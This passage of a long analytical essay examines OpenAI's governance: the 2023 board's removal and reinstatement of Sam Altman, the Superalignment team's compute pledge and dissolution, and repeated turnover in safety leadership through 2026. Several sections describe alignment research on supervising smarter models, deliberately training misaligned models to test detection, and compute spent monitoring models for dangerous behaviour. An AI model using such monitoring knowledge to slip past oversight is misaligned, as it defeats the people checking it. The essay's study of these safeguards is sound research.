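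Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages over 14 hours that night. When Altman asked at about 2.30 on Monday morning whether things were going well or badly, she replied, "Sam this is very bad." The directors did not want him in their meeting and were convinced that he had to go.

The situation turned against the board on Monday, when Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. Nadella offered to take every OpenAI employee, and staff signed a letter threatening to follow the two men unless the directors resigned. Murati signed first. Sutskever, who had helped dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

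On Tuesday 21 November, the directors agreed to reinstate Altman. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, as chair, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. OpenAI later announced a non-voting observer seat for Microsoft.

The directors opposed to Altman still had a majority. With Altman and Brockman gone, the old board had four members, and three of them remained against Altman after Sutskever changed his mind. They used their majority to obtain some concessions. D'Angelo stayed on the board, although Altman had insisted that everyone who supported his removal should resign. Altman and Brockman returned to the company without board seats, although Altman regained his less than four months later. Altman also accepted an investigation into his conduct.

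### What the directors could have prevented

The board's easiest mistake to avoid was announcing the dismissal without explaining it. Employees who read the announcement could not tell whether Altman had concealed a skipped safety review, a private investment or something much smaller. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about the alleged lack of candour and called the dismissal "amateur city", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told the court the board had given him little justification either. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* recounted that Shear, whom the directors had chosen, threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence of wrongdoing.

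The directors had reason to be careful, because their best documents came from Murati and publishing her screenshots would have exposed her. But Toner had learned for herself that Altman had overstated the safety approvals for GPT-4, and the board could have described that incident on Friday without revealing any source. This might not have persuaded the staff, but it would at least have given them something to weigh against their loyalty to Altman.

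The directors could also have secured Murati's support before the vote, or discovered that they would not get it. She had supplied much of their evidence, but she did not defend them after they appointed her. Toner testified that Murati was "strikingly unsupportive" and showed no interest in telling her team that her own complaints had contributed to the decision. Murati was unwilling to serve unless the board could legitimise the dismissal. Toner thought that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, without realising "that she was the wind", and that she could have legitimised the dismissal herself.

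Murati gave a different account. She testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and had not been transparent, according to live notes on the trial by Robertson, Lopatto and Field. She thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Someone can think that a chief executive is a bad manager and also that dismissing him overnight would be worse. The directors needed to find out whether Murati thought this before choosing her to replace him. An outside successor would have been harder to arrange in secret, and two candidates reportedly turned the board down once the crisis had begun.

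The staff letter showed that the board could lose nearly all of OpenAI's employees if it refused to reinstate Altman. The usual count is that 745 of 770 employees signed, or 97%, and the total eventually passed 750. But employees could sign without having confidence in Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to be less committed to safety. She thought Altman's return was the best way to keep the company from falling apart.

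Her reasoning shows how nearly everyone can end up signing such a letter. An employee who disliked Altman might have preferred a stable OpenAI under someone else. But once most colleagues seemed ready to leave, the only choices left were OpenAI with Altman or a nearly empty company without him. Altman told staff after his return that the company had not lost a single employee, so nobody knows how many would have left.

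Financial incentives strengthened the employees' threat to leave. OpenAI was preparing a share sale, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that valued the company at $86 billion and would let employees sell some of their shares. The dismissal put the sale in doubt. As Microsoft considered hiring OpenAI's staff, Lightcap estimated that paying them for their equity would cost $25 billion without Sutskever's vested shares, or $29 billion with them. The lower figure averages about $32 million for each of 770 employees, though founders and early recruits would have held far more than most. If the board had waited until the sale closed, employees would have had one less immediate reason to revolt, but they would still have owned shares whose value depended on the company's survival.

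The directors had the least control over Microsoft, which had put $10 billion in cash and computing credits into OpenAI under their latest agreement. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes, Microsoft also had rights to all the intellectual property OpenAI developed before or during the agreement, except for AGI. Microsoft already had the money, the chips and access to the technology, so it needed only the people. Nadella's offer of jobs let OpenAI's employees leave without abandoning their work. Zilis, a witness for Musk, recalled Nadella describing Microsoft as "below them, above them, around them".

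The board might have softened Microsoft's response by briefing Nadella properly before the announcement, but it could not have stopped Microsoft from hiring OpenAI's employees. Murati was also worried that researchers would go to Google DeepMind or Musk's company, so employees would have had other offers even if Microsoft had made none.

### Was it a dispute about safety?

Toner first gave the board's reasons publicly in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that Altman had withheld information, including his ownership of OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Around the same time, she and McCauley argued in the *Economist* that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself (Fortune, 2024).

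McCauley's deposition is more specific. Asked about six incidents, she agreed that each had contributed to the decision or deepened the directors' concern. Musk's lawyers framed the questions, so the list shouldn't be treated as the board's own ranking. Four of the six had a direct connection with safety:

- **The safety expert.** Altman was slow to help add an AI safety specialist to the board.
- **The GPT-4 features.** In late 2022, Altman told the directors that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.
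- **The test in India.** Altman did not tell the directors about a release of GPT-4 in India that had not gone through the joint safety board.
- **GPT-4 Turbo.** Altman said that the legal department had told him this model did not need a safety board review. The directors had seen screenshots suggesting otherwise.

The other two incidents were the release of ChatGPT, which the board had not known about in advance, and Altman's claim that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board. McCauley denied having said so. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things".

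In a letter to Altman, the US legislators Warren and Trahan wrote that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the safety board had approved it. Microsoft initially denied this, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee reported it. This outside account confirms that the test took place without approval, but it does not establish when Altman knew.

The evidence about GPT-4 Turbo became stronger after the crisis. Murati testified that Altman had told her the lawyers saw no need for a safety review. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (2026). She had checked with Kwon, then head of the legal department, and found that his account and Altman's were "not the same thing", according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman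 Allegedly Lying to Her*. She also called the difference a "misalignment", a milder word than "lie". Sutskever, who had put the episode in his memo, admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through a safety review.

OpenAI maintains that safety concerns did not cause Altman's dismissal, based on a review by the law firm WilmerHale. Between December 2023 and March 2024, the firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about "product safety or security", the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. It concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors' original announcement had accurately described their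 reasons, but that they had acted too quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond.

WilmerHale found only that Altman's conduct did not oblige the board to remove him, not that the board was wrong to do so. The board could have had good grounds for dismissing him even if it was also free to keep him.

The review has its own weaknesses. The board committee that commissioned it consisted of Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board as part of the settlement that restored Altman. McCauley testified that she doubted Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had earlier proposed him as a director and Taylor had said he had known Altman for a long time. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to question either man's independence. A larger problem is that OpenAI released only a summary, so outsiders cannot check how the law firm classified false statements about safety reviews.

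The two accounts may be less opposed than they look. In a dispute about safety, people know roughly the same facts but disagree about the risk, as when directors want to stop a model that the chief executive wants to release. None of McCauley's six incidents was of that kind. In the GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo incidents, the complaint was that Altman had misstated whether the people responsible for reviewing a model had done so, which a director could find intolerable even if they thought the model was harmless.

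Such a complaint still has serious consequences for safety. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior who lacks information has little real authority. False information can leave her even worse off, because a director who knows she hasn't heard from the reviewers can ask to hear from them, while one who believes they approved all three features has no reason to ask. McCauley made a similar point about OpenAI, testifying that Altman was not forthcoming enough for its unusual structure to function, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

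There is also some evidence that the directors had a broader fear of Altman controlling AGI. During the Sunday night exchange, Murati told him that the directors didn't care if everyone quit and just did not want his "hand on agi". She was describing other people's motives in the middle of a crisis, but her account fits with a belief that a man who misled his overseers about small matters should not be in charge of a very powerful system. WilmerHale's list of excluded causes includes product safety and the pace of development, but it does not rule out that belief.

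Other evidence points to ordinary management problems. Murati testified that her concerns were "completely management related". Shear said at the time that the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. Sutskever's memo dealt largely with how Altman treated his executives, though he told the court that this conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI, 93.5 The Lloyd reported.

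The dismissal is best understood as a dispute about whether the board was getting honest information. Several of the most important examples came from safety reviews, which Taylor left out when he called the dismissal "simply a breakdown in trust" (quoted in OODAloop, 2024). There is no good evidence that the board tried to stop a dangerous model and lost, as calling it a safety conflict outright would suggest.

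### Poor execution or dependence

Plenty of evidence suggests that this board did the job badly. Sutskever himself thought that the process was rushed and that the directors were inexperienced "in board matters". He had wrongly expected employees not to feel strongly either way, although he was a co-founder who worked among them. On this view, a more capable board would have succeeded, and the lesson of November 2023 is to investigate properly, line up a successor and explain the decision.

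But the behaviour of Murati and Sutskever does not fit that explanation well. Murati had supplied the screenshots and Sutskever had written the memo, so they knew the case against Altman better than almost anyone. A clearer announcement would have told them nothing new, yet both supported his return. Sutskever testified that he changed his position "because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed". He had not been persuaded that the accusations were false, and he was still criticising Altman's conduct at the trial in 2026.

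One point in favor of the first explanation is that OpenAI was in danger by then partly because the directors had handled Friday so badly. With evidence, notice to Microsoft and a committed successor, fewer people might have signed the letter, and people might never have come to expect that everyone was leaving.

The board needed secrecy to remove Altman because careful preparation risked alerting him. This prevented it from checking its evidence or gathering support. Only four of the six directors supported removing him, so if one of them had changed sides before the vote, the board would have split three to three and Altman would have stayed. Sutskever, one of the four, did change sides within three days of the announcement. If the directors had first interviewed the six executives and employees whom lawyers later asked Sutskever about, and each had an independent one-in-ten chance of telling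 Altman, there would have been about a 47% chance that he heard of the plan in time to try to persuade a wavering director.

A board with more outside directors, and without the chief executive as a member, could solve part of that problem. It could investigate openly because it would still have a majority if it lost a vote or two, and it could hire a law firm before the dismissal instead of after it. OpenAI has since made changes to its board that are relevant to this weakness.

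Poor execution probably explains why the decision collapsed so quickly and why the employees united against it so completely. But better preparation would not have changed OpenAI's dependence on staff and capital. The board would still have had to keep enough senior researchers and stay on workable terms with the company that supplied OpenAI's chips. It would also have been asking people with valuable shares to accept a loss for reasons they could not fully verify. A well-prepared board might have won in November 2023, when the charge was dishonesty and it had documents to support it. Its chances would be worse in a dispute over a risk that had not yet materialised, because the evidence is usually less definite.

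Toner's remark about destroying the company has the same problem. A board that has a duty to a mission and none to investors can in principle accept the end of its company if that makes the world safer, and an ordinary corporate board could not threaten this so freely. But closing OpenAI in November 2023 would not have stopped its research, because most of the staff would have continued the same work at Microsoft, under directors who answered to shareholders.

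## Computing power and staff: the Superalignment team

Ilya Sutskever co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team when he lost his seat on the company's board in November 2023. OpenAI had publicly promised the team computing power. The team had no say over releases, so its influence depended on its research. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, ten months after announcing it.

### What OpenAI promised in July 2023

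Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. In 2023, OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. The method works only when people can tell which answer is better. If a model much cleverer than its judges wrote a long program with a hidden flaw, the judges might miss the flaw and reward the model anyway.

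OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would try to solve this problem within four years. The company wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, who had worked at DeepMind. The team had about 20 members that summer.

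The announcement contains the pledge in two forms. Near the top, OpenAI wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", where "compute" means computing power. Further down, it wrote that it would dedicate the 20% "over the next four years" to the problem of superintelligence alignment, and that it expected many teams to contribute. The opening reads as a promise of computing power to the new team, but in the later passage OpenAI promised it to a field of research in which the team was only its main bet.

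Leike described the pledge in the broader way at the time. He told Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the compute was for solving the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team". For example, his team might develop a method, and another team that was better at large-scale engineering might use most of the chips. He also said that "secured" covered all the compute OpenAI could already use or had ordered.

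Leike plainly expected his team to have plenty of computing power, though it is too simple to say that OpenAI owed the team a fifth of its chips. In *24* (Filan, 2023), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he said that the pledge assured the researchers that "there will be compute to do this". He thought OpenAI had picked 20% because it was large enough to show that the company was serious. A much larger figure could have made people doubt whether OpenAI could still train frontier models. He was also confident that the team could get more computing power if it had a good plan for using it.

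### Why the team needed chips

Some safety research can be done on paper, but testing a safety method on a large model means running the model many times and often retraining it. The Superalignment team depended on such testing more than most, because its strategy was to "turn compute into alignment", as Leike put it to Filan. The team wanted to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, check that the system could be trusted, and then run it on a very large scale, with the number of artificial researchers rising in proportion to the number of chips.

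The steps before that also needed chips. One was to have AI models help people judge other models' work, for instance by pointing out a bug that a person could then confirm. Giving the critic model more compute improves its criticism. Another was to automate the study of a model's internal workings, which takes more compute the larger the model is. The team also planned to train misaligned models on purpose to test whether its methods caught them, which meant using compute on models that OpenAI could never sell.

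Some useful experiments need less computing power. To study how people might supervise an AI system smarter than they are, the team had a small model stand in for the people and a large model stand in for the system. In one version, which Leike described to Filan, the researchers divided a set of problems into easy ones, which the small model got right, and harder ones, and looked for ways to make the large model do well on all of them. In December 2023, the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

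Leike gave Filan an example of how such research could matter in a dispute over a release. A company has a capable system that is probably safe, but a few experts are still worried. Every week of delay costs the company, say, a billion dollars. The experts look into their worries for a week, find nothing conclusive and ask for another week, and the pressure on them grows. Leike thought the way to avoid this was to become very good at measuring how aligned a system is, because a good measurement could settle the dispute, whether for or against release.

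### How much was 20%?

The value of the pledge depends on which computing capacity OpenAI meant to commit a fifth of, and for how long. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company has 100 units of computing capacity in 2023 and its capacity triples every year. A unit is a fixed set of chips running for a year.

If the pledge means a fifth of the 2023 chips, the researchers get 20 units every year. If it means a fifth of one year's computing, spread over four years, they get 5 units a year. The last column shows what they would get if the company promised 20% of the computing power it had each year.

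| Year | Total capacity | 20 units every year | 20 units over four years | Fixed 20% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) | 20 (20%) |
| 2024 | 300 | 20 (6.7%) | 5 (1.7%) | 60 (20%) |
| 2025 | 900 | 20 (2.2%) | 5 (0.6%) | 180 (20%) |
| 2026 | 2,700 | 20 (0.7%) | 5 (0.2%) | 540 (20%) |
| All four years | 4,000 | 80 (2%) | 20 (0.5%) | 800 (20%) |

Over four years, the fixed share provides ten times as much compute as 20 units a year and forty times as much as 20 units in total. OpenAI's words "secured to date" rule out a fixed share. When Filan asked whether OpenAI would keep roughly the same proportion as it acquired more chips, Leike said it would depend on how things went. But many people thought OpenAI had promised a fixed share. Wiblin introduced his interview by saying that OpenAI would give the project over 20% of its computational resources, although one of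 his listeners had noticed that a fifth of the compute secured so far might end up being small.

The pledge is more generous if it counts chips on order. If the hypothetical company had already ordered all the chips it would run in 2024, the researchers' fifth would be 60 units, still 20% of the total that year. Their share would then fall to 6.7% in 2025 and 2.2% in 2026, so counting the orders would delay the decline by a year.

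A shrinking share of computing power can limit a safety team's research because the team has to study the newest models. If those models grow as fast as the company's capacity, an experiment that takes 2 units in 2023 takes 54 in 2026, which is more than two years' allowance. With 20 units, the team could still run the same experiments in 2026 as in 2023, or study small models, but it would have to guess whether its results applied to the newest models.

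In August 2026, OpenAI used the same percentage to describe the extra computing power needed to monitor models for dangerous behaviour, which is separate from the research budget promised in 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). One advantage of an overhead over the old pledge is that, if the company monitors all its large training runs, the computing power used for monitoring grows with the runs, without anyone having to request a new allocation.

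### Refused requests

The main account of what the team received is *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), an investigation that Fortune published on 21 May 2024, days after the team ended. Kahn spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, all of them anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their shares in OpenAI or both.

According to these sources, the team received its chips through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra capacity, known as "flex" compute, for new projects. Senior managers routinely rejected the Superalignment team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions.

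One source said nobody had given the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. The team didn't know whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The same source said the compute shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

Leaving most of the compute until late may have made sense, because Leike had told Wiblin in 2023 that none of the existing methods was ready to run at scale and that the need would be greatest once there was an automated researcher to run. But in the invented example, a team that accepted 1 unit a year for three years and the other 17 in 2026 would receive only 0.6% of the company's capacity in that final year. The late date also protects OpenAI from criticism, because it can say until July 2027 that it still has time to keep its promise.

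Kahn concluded that OpenAI never delivered the 20%. His sources agreed that the team had received nothing close to a fifth of the compute secured as of July 2023. That counts against OpenAI if it owed the whole amount in the first year, but only ten months of the four years had passed. If the company meant to spread the 20% evenly, the team could have received about 4% by then without OpenAI breaking the pledge. The article doesn't give the team's actual allocation, so it is unclear whether leadership broke the pledge or kept to an ungenerous version of it.

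The account of the refusals is better supported because Leike confirmed part of it under his own name, though in milder terms than the headline. After resigning, he wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that it was getting harder to do the research.

Five sources said the team's shortage of computing power grew worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman. Sutskever never returned to work at OpenAI, and they said that after Thanksgiving he had no access to the team's work and did not help direct it. They believed he had been the only member of the team with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for its chips. One source objected that the shortage had existed from the beginning.

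Both accounts could be true, since an existing shortage can get worse, but they suggest different remedies. If the shortage began only when Sutskever left, a new head with enough influence might have fixed it. If the team was already short of chips while Sutskever, a co-founder and board member, was leading it, a leader's influence wasn't enough to secure them.

### The resignations and the end of the team

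Sutskever announced on Tuesday 14 May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI. Leike followed immediately, posting "I resigned" without giving a reason. He explained his decision on Friday, which Kahn gives as the date of the resignation, but Fortune (2024) had already quoted his post on Wednesday morning.

Leike wrote then that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world for this research, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*, but he had long disagreed with leadership about the company's priorities. Quartz reported that the disagreement had finally reached what he called a "breaking point".

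On the same Friday, OpenAI confirmed that the team no longer existed. It said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024). Kahn reports that the company told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

OpenAI said that the integration had begun "weeks ago", as Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported. If so, the departure of the team's leaders did not start its breakup, because OpenAI's leadership was already moving the work elsewhere while Leike was still in charge. That change may have been one of his reasons for leaving.

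Altman first replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. In a longer statement on Saturday, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns and would need "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. They added that there was "no proven playbook" for the path to AGI and that empirical understanding could help, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*.

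Neowin took this to mean that OpenAI preferred testing real products during development to anticipating a hypothetical superintelligence. This reading is fair but slightly strong, since the statement also promised safety research on different timescales. But the Superalignment team had existed to work on problems that current models did not yet have, and a company that learned about safety mainly from its current models would have less need for it.

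### Where the staff and the work went

John Schulman, another co-founder, took over the work, which became part of OpenAI's general safety research, according to The Decoder. Some of the remaining researchers moved to teams where they could continue similar projects.

There is a reasonable argument for spreading safety staff across the company. Axios noted that Google and Meta had done the same, and all three companies argued that safety work should happen everywhere rather than in one isolated group. Holmes took the idea seriously in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Leike himself had told Filan in 2023 that he valued being close to OpenAI's other teams because they could show him whether his methods worked on real models.

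OpenAI had already tried something similar with an earlier alignment team, half of which worked on making the company's then-current models behave well. After ChatGPT succeeded, this work spread to many other teams, which seems to have helped it. Leike estimated that it came to involve more than a hundred people, perhaps several hundred.

But that work made ChatGPT a better product, so the product teams wanted it. The Superalignment team had taken over the other half, the research on future problems, which no customer was asking for. If the people doing that research were spread among other groups, they would have to compete with work that produced results sooner, and they would no longer have a leader whose job was to request chips for them. According to Axios, critics of the reorganisations argued that a separate team is the best way to get safety work resources and a place in decisions.

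Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, gave the best-known count of departures. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he said that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by August. Goldman names eight people who left after Sutskever and Leike did. They include Schulman, who had taken over the work only in May, and Collin Burns, whom Leike had credited with leading the research on how models generalise from easy problems to hard ones.

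Kokotajlo's figures are approximate, and OpenAI has not published its own. He had left before most of the departures he counted, but still had friends on the safety staff. The total also depends on who counts as working on AGI safety. He included people outside the Superalignment team and excluded those who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing products. He could not speak for everyone's reasons, and said the departures were uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up". Still, a fall from 30 to 16 in a few months is hard to explain as ordinary turnover. In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record on safety and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

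Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. If this one former employee's account is accurate, the researchers had trouble getting both the computing power they needed to produce findings and permission to publish them.

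Leike continued the research at Anthropic, where his team's work is close to the programme that OpenAI announced in 2023. According to his website, as copied by Longterm Wiki, the team works on aligning an automated alignment researcher, helping people oversee AI, and understanding how a strong model learns from a weak supervisor. OpenAI can use whatever Anthropic publishes, so its models may benefit. But Leike can no longer run experiments on OpenAI's unreleased models or argue with the people who decide when to release them.

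### What became of the pledge

In July 2024, five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) wrote to Altman with twelve questions about safety and employment at OpenAI. They first asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research, and if not, what percentage it was dedicating.

Jason Kwon, by then the chief strategy officer, replied within two weeks that OpenAI would keep its promise to allocate 20% of its computing power to safety-related research over multiple years, NDTV reported. He wrote that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company. Altman publicly repeated the commitment as at least 20% for safety, according to The Decoder.

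OpenAI was right that more than one team could use the chips, since its original announcement had said so. But the announcement had reserved them for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and it described the team's research as additional to the existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT. A pledge to "safety" can include that existing work. To use invented figures again, suppose a company already uses 12 of its 100 units to make its current products safe. It would need only 8 more to meet a 20% pledge to safety, but a 20% pledge to superintelligence alignment would require 20 units for that work alone.

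The senators' letter asked OpenAI for a percentage, and OpenAI replied by repeating its promise. Outsiders could check whether OpenAI was keeping that promise only if it disclosed how much compute it had secured by July 2023, which projects counted and how much compute those projects had used so far.

### Scarce chips or low priority?

If Kahn's sources are right about the refusals, the team did not control its own budget, even if every refusal was sensible. The executives who decided on its requests also had to find chips for the next model, and the team had nobody else to ask.

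The refusals alone don't show that leadership had rejected safety work. Every research group at a frontier developer wants more chips than it has, so managers have to refuse some requests. Suppose they refused eight out of ten of the Superalignment team's flex requests. If they refused every other group as often, the cause was probably scarcity. If they refused only three out of ten requests from the groups building products, the safety team had a low priority. Kahn's article has no figures for other groups, and people who knew the team's work well may not have known how often other groups were refused.

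However, the public pledge makes scarcity a weaker excuse. OpenAI made the promise in July 2023 knowing that chips were scarce and that it wanted to train larger models. Leike had even described the 20% as leaving enough for those models. Giving the team the same priority as any other group might have been fair as ordinary management, but the promise was supposed to give its research higher priority.

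Leadership may also have decided that the research wasn't worth the chips. OpenAI had told the public that superintelligence might arrive within the decade, so it could hardly have reasoned that AGI was decades away and worries about it were overblown, which Goldman noted was the view of some prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun. It could consistently have believed that testing current models would teach it more, which is roughly what Altman and Brockman wrote. Reasonable people can hold that view, but an executive who refuses chips settles the question without having to defend it to the researchers, the board or the public.

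The suspicion that Altman's allies punished the team for Sutskever's vote is harder to support. The timing the five sources described fits it, but also fits a simpler explanation. A team whose most influential member has stopped coming to work will lose more arguments over chips, even if nobody resents the team. The account from the source who remembered shortages before November 2023 is also some evidence that punishment was not the whole cause.

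OpenAI could have made a firmer promise by setting the team's share as a percentage of current capacity, listing the work that counted, and having someone outside the research management track the use. A large fixed share might have wasted chips, since the researchers in the invented example would have 540 units to use in 2026, and Leike admitted in 2023 that his team was still working out how to use its allocation wisely. A right to draw on the share would avoid most of the waste if any chips the team did not claim for a quarter went back to everyone else. The team would then have had first claim on the chips, instead of having to wait for managers to provide them, as it did. But leadership could still have escaped the promise by dissolving the team, unless that also required the board's consent.

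## Security of the post: reorganisations, dismissals and resignations

OpenAI's leadership disbanded the Superalignment team without having to answer the team's arguments. It has the same power over other safety posts, and can merge a safety lead's team into another, put the lead under a different executive, leave the post empty after the lead goes, or dismiss the lead.

A reorganisation is less likely than a dismissal to make people ask for a reason, because companies reorganise often, the staff usually keep their jobs and the work officially continues.

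Leadership's power to remove a safety lead can limit dissent even when nobody uses it. Suppose a safety lead believes that each serious objection carries a 10% chance that she will lose her post. If she raises ten, she has about a 35% chance of keeping it. A lead who wants to stay will save her objections for the worst cases. On a Toyota production line, any worker can pull a cord that stops the factory, and nobody may punish them for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a person who says no to an AI decision needs the same protection.

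### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company. In the same announcement, he said his team was closing. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", by which he meant roughly able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this claim controversial.

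The Obsolete Newsletter, which covers the AI industry, reproduced his message to colleagues, in which he said he wanted to publish freely and be more independent. He had helped write OpenAI's rules on publication and accepted that a company needs some, but he wrote that "the constraints have become too much". He also wrote that he had told the executives and the board a fair amount about what OpenAI needed to do. The parting seems to have been friendly, since OpenAI offered to support his new work. He did not explain in the message why the team was closed.

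The team's economists moved to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the other members joined various teams. Brundage helped transfer some projects to a Mission Alignment team that his colleague Joshua Achiam was building. In February 2026, OpenAI disbanded that team too, reassigned its members and made Achiam chief futurist, according to *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026). Çıtak linked the change to a wider effort to integrate safety and mission work across research and products. Achiam had left the company by mid-August, Axios reported in *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

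Some of Brundage's projects may therefore have changed hands twice in sixteen months, though OpenAI never announced that it would stop them. The people who moved may still be doing similar work, but OpenAI lost a post whose holder was supposed to tell executives and directors whether the company was ready. Anyone on a product team can still tell them, but must fit this around another job.

### Three heads of preparedness

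Aleksander Mądry was the first head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm and designed protections against it. In July 2024, OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning without announcing the change, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A former senior employee told the newsletter that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any power.

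Joaquin Quiñonero Candela succeeded him, and neither man held the job for a full year. In April 2025, Candela announced on LinkedIn that he had become an intern on a healthcare team three weeks earlier. He described this as a happy return to hands-on work after many years in management, and OpenAI's spokesperson gave a similar account. The next known head, Dylan Scandinaro, came from Anthropic in February 2026 and held the job for about five months. He then moved to studying AI that improves itself, which TNW called a narrower and probably harder brief.

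In 2025, OpenAI said it had put all governance of these risks under the Safety Advisory Group and divided the preparedness work among several teams, including those for evaluations and safeguards. A spokesperson said the group's one-year terms balanced continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives". Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at the company for five years, then chaired the group, and the spokesperson said she was in effect running all the governance work. She left OpenAI in July 2026.

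The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of that month. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson told TNW that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams now do the work, but the accounts differ on whether to call the result a team. TNW had objected that no single team now saw all the risks together. Jain's role partly answers this objection, although she also runs the rest of safety. OpenAI did not need to amend the *Preparedness Framework* to make the change, because the framework does not specify which team writes the Capabilities Report.

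The evidence doesn't establish that OpenAI removes safety heads who object, because nobody has shown that Mądry, Candela or Scandinaro lost the post over a particular objection. Turnover was also high elsewhere in the company. TNW cited a count of twelve executives who had left OpenAI in 2026 by mid-August, including the former operating chief and the chief revenue officer.

Frequent changes can weaken a safety role, whatever the motive for them. A new head needs time to learn which tests the company has promised and which executives keep their word. Of the five staff members on OpenAI's original Safety and Security Committee of May 2024, only two still had the same or similar jobs by April 2025. A former employee wrote to Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed", and that even from inside it was hard to tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise, or who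 was working on it.

### Safety and research under one executive

In spring 2026, OpenAI's safety teams began reporting to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, while security went to Greg Brockman, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026), which relied on The Information's reporting. In July, Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left after two years in the job. Jain replaced him on an interim basis, reporting to Glaese.

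Chen gave his reason in a memo seen by WIRED, writing that the demands on safety were growing because "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and the time between releases had become much shorter.

There is a good case for putting one executive in charge of both safety and model training. A separate safety team may first study a model months after the important decisions about its training were made. It can then test the model and add filters, but it may be too late to train the model differently. An executive in charge of both groups can order the change while it is still easy to make. TNW added that a central risk team can become a place where warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on", and that many security organisations have moved their specialists closer to the engineers for this reason.

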